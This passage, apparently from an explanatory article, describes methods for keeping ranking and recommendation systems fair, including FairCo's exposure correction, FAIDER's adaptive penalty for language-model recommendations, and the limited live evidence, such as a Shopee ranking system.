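The proof requires that ranking a group at the top gives it at least as much exposure per unit of relevance as the other group gets. This condition fails in the earlier example, where three men are twice as relevant as three women and no ranking gives the men enough exposure. The men's shortfall would keep growing no matter how large their correction became.

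The relevance estimates must also have settled, and raw clicks are a poor source for them. Suppose two articles each appeal to half of all users, and one is always ranked first. The first gets clicks from 50% of users and the second from about 32%, because fewer users see it. If a site treats those click rates as relevance, exposure appears exactly proportional to relevance, and the site reports no disparity. FairCo avoids this by dividing each click by the probability that the user saw the item.

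In simulations with 30 news articles and 3,000 users, FairCo greatly reduced unfairness with only a small loss in ranking quality, and a λ of 0.01 worked in every experiment. It also worked on film ratings, with film companies as the groups. The choice of fairness measure still mattered, because exposure could become less fair when Morik and colleagues made clicks proportional to relevance.

### Raising the weight after each violation

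Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, adapt a penalty weight for recommendations by large language models. They compare each list with items associated with similar users of another gender, using a numerical measure of how far apart the texts are in meaning. A list counts as a violation if the largest distance is above a threshold. The system builds a list item by item, choosing the candidate with the highest

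log-probability − λ × distance

and then updates λ. The developer picks a target violation rate, α, and a step size, η. A violation raises the weight by η(1 − α), and a list without one lowers it by ηα, though never below zero. With the settings in the paper, α = 0.05 and η = 0.05, a violation adds 0.0475 and a compliant list takes off 0.0025, so it takes 19 compliant lists to undo one violation.

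Adding up the updates over T lists gives

share of lists that violate ≤ α + (final weight − initial weight) ÷ (ηT)

This follows from simple arithmetic and holds for any sequence of users. By itself it may be useless, because if every list violates the threshold, the weight rises by 0.0475 each time and the right-hand side is exactly 100%.

To make the bound useful, Wu and He assume that violations never happen when the weight is at or above some value λ*. The weight then can't rise much past λ*, and the last term shrinks as T grows. If λ* is 4 and the weight starts at zero, the bound is 86% after 100 lists, 13% after 1,000 and 5.8% after 10,000. The assumption fails if the system sometimes has no acceptable candidates to choose from, and the developer usually won't know λ*.

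With fixed weights from 0 to 4 on film data, heavier weights steadily reduced how much recommendations changed when only the user's gender changed. Ranking quality also fell, and faster at the heavier weights. Across four tests, the adaptive version's recommendations changed 20% to 45% less than those of an earlier method that rewrites prompts, and it ranked items better. In three of the four, its recommendations also changed less than those of a strict version that never returns a list over the threshold. This is possible because the threshold applies to comparisons between different users, while the test changes one user's gender.

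However, the paper doesn't report how often lists broke the threshold, which is what the bound applies to. The candidate items in the experiments were also supplied in advance, so the experiments didn't test whether a language model would propose enough acceptable ones.

### An average is not a ceiling

FairCo limits the average gap and FAIDER limits how often violations occur, but neither stops disparity from rising between one round and the next. In the table of seven users, even the average gap rises after users 5 and 6. The 5% violations FAIDER allows can be of any size, come all at once, and all fall on the same kind of user.

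The signed gap can average zero without ever shrinking in size. Under the reweighting that alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, the two groups take turns being behind by 0.8, so the average over any even number of rounds is zero. Taking turns may be fair enough for articles, but a bank that has promised not to increase the gap still has to compare each scorer with the previous one.

Feedback makes that comparison harder because, before launch, the bank can test the new scorer only on people who haven't reacted to it. The bank could score a random tenth of applicants with the new scorer and the rest with the old one, then compare the two groups' outcomes. To learn about people like Gus, it would also have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off and accept some losses. Even then, the trial could miss reactions that spread through the whole population, such as advice on how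 to raise a score.

### Little evidence from live systems

Jin, Morik, Wu, Palit and their colleagues all tested their methods on simulated populations or stored data. Palit and colleagues give two reasons why live evidence on lending is scarce. Ordinary credit datasets come from a single acceptance rule, so they can't show how people would react to a different rule. To measure long-term harm directly, a lender would have to use rules it expected to hurt people, which is unethical and conflicts with fair-lending regulations.

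The closest live example is a ranking system at the shopping company Shopee, described in *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The system adjusts its own penalty weights about every four hours, using measured violations of business limits such as a maximum fall in orders. It ran without manual intervention in two countries, so adaptive weights can work in a large commercial ranking system, although none of its limits concerned fairness between groups.

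Its live results also differed widely from tests on stored data. Over seven rounds in one country, the offline measure of sales predicted gains of 18% to 42%, but actual sales ranged from 3.6% below the comparison group to 9.2% above it. The size and even the direction of the error varied across business measures.
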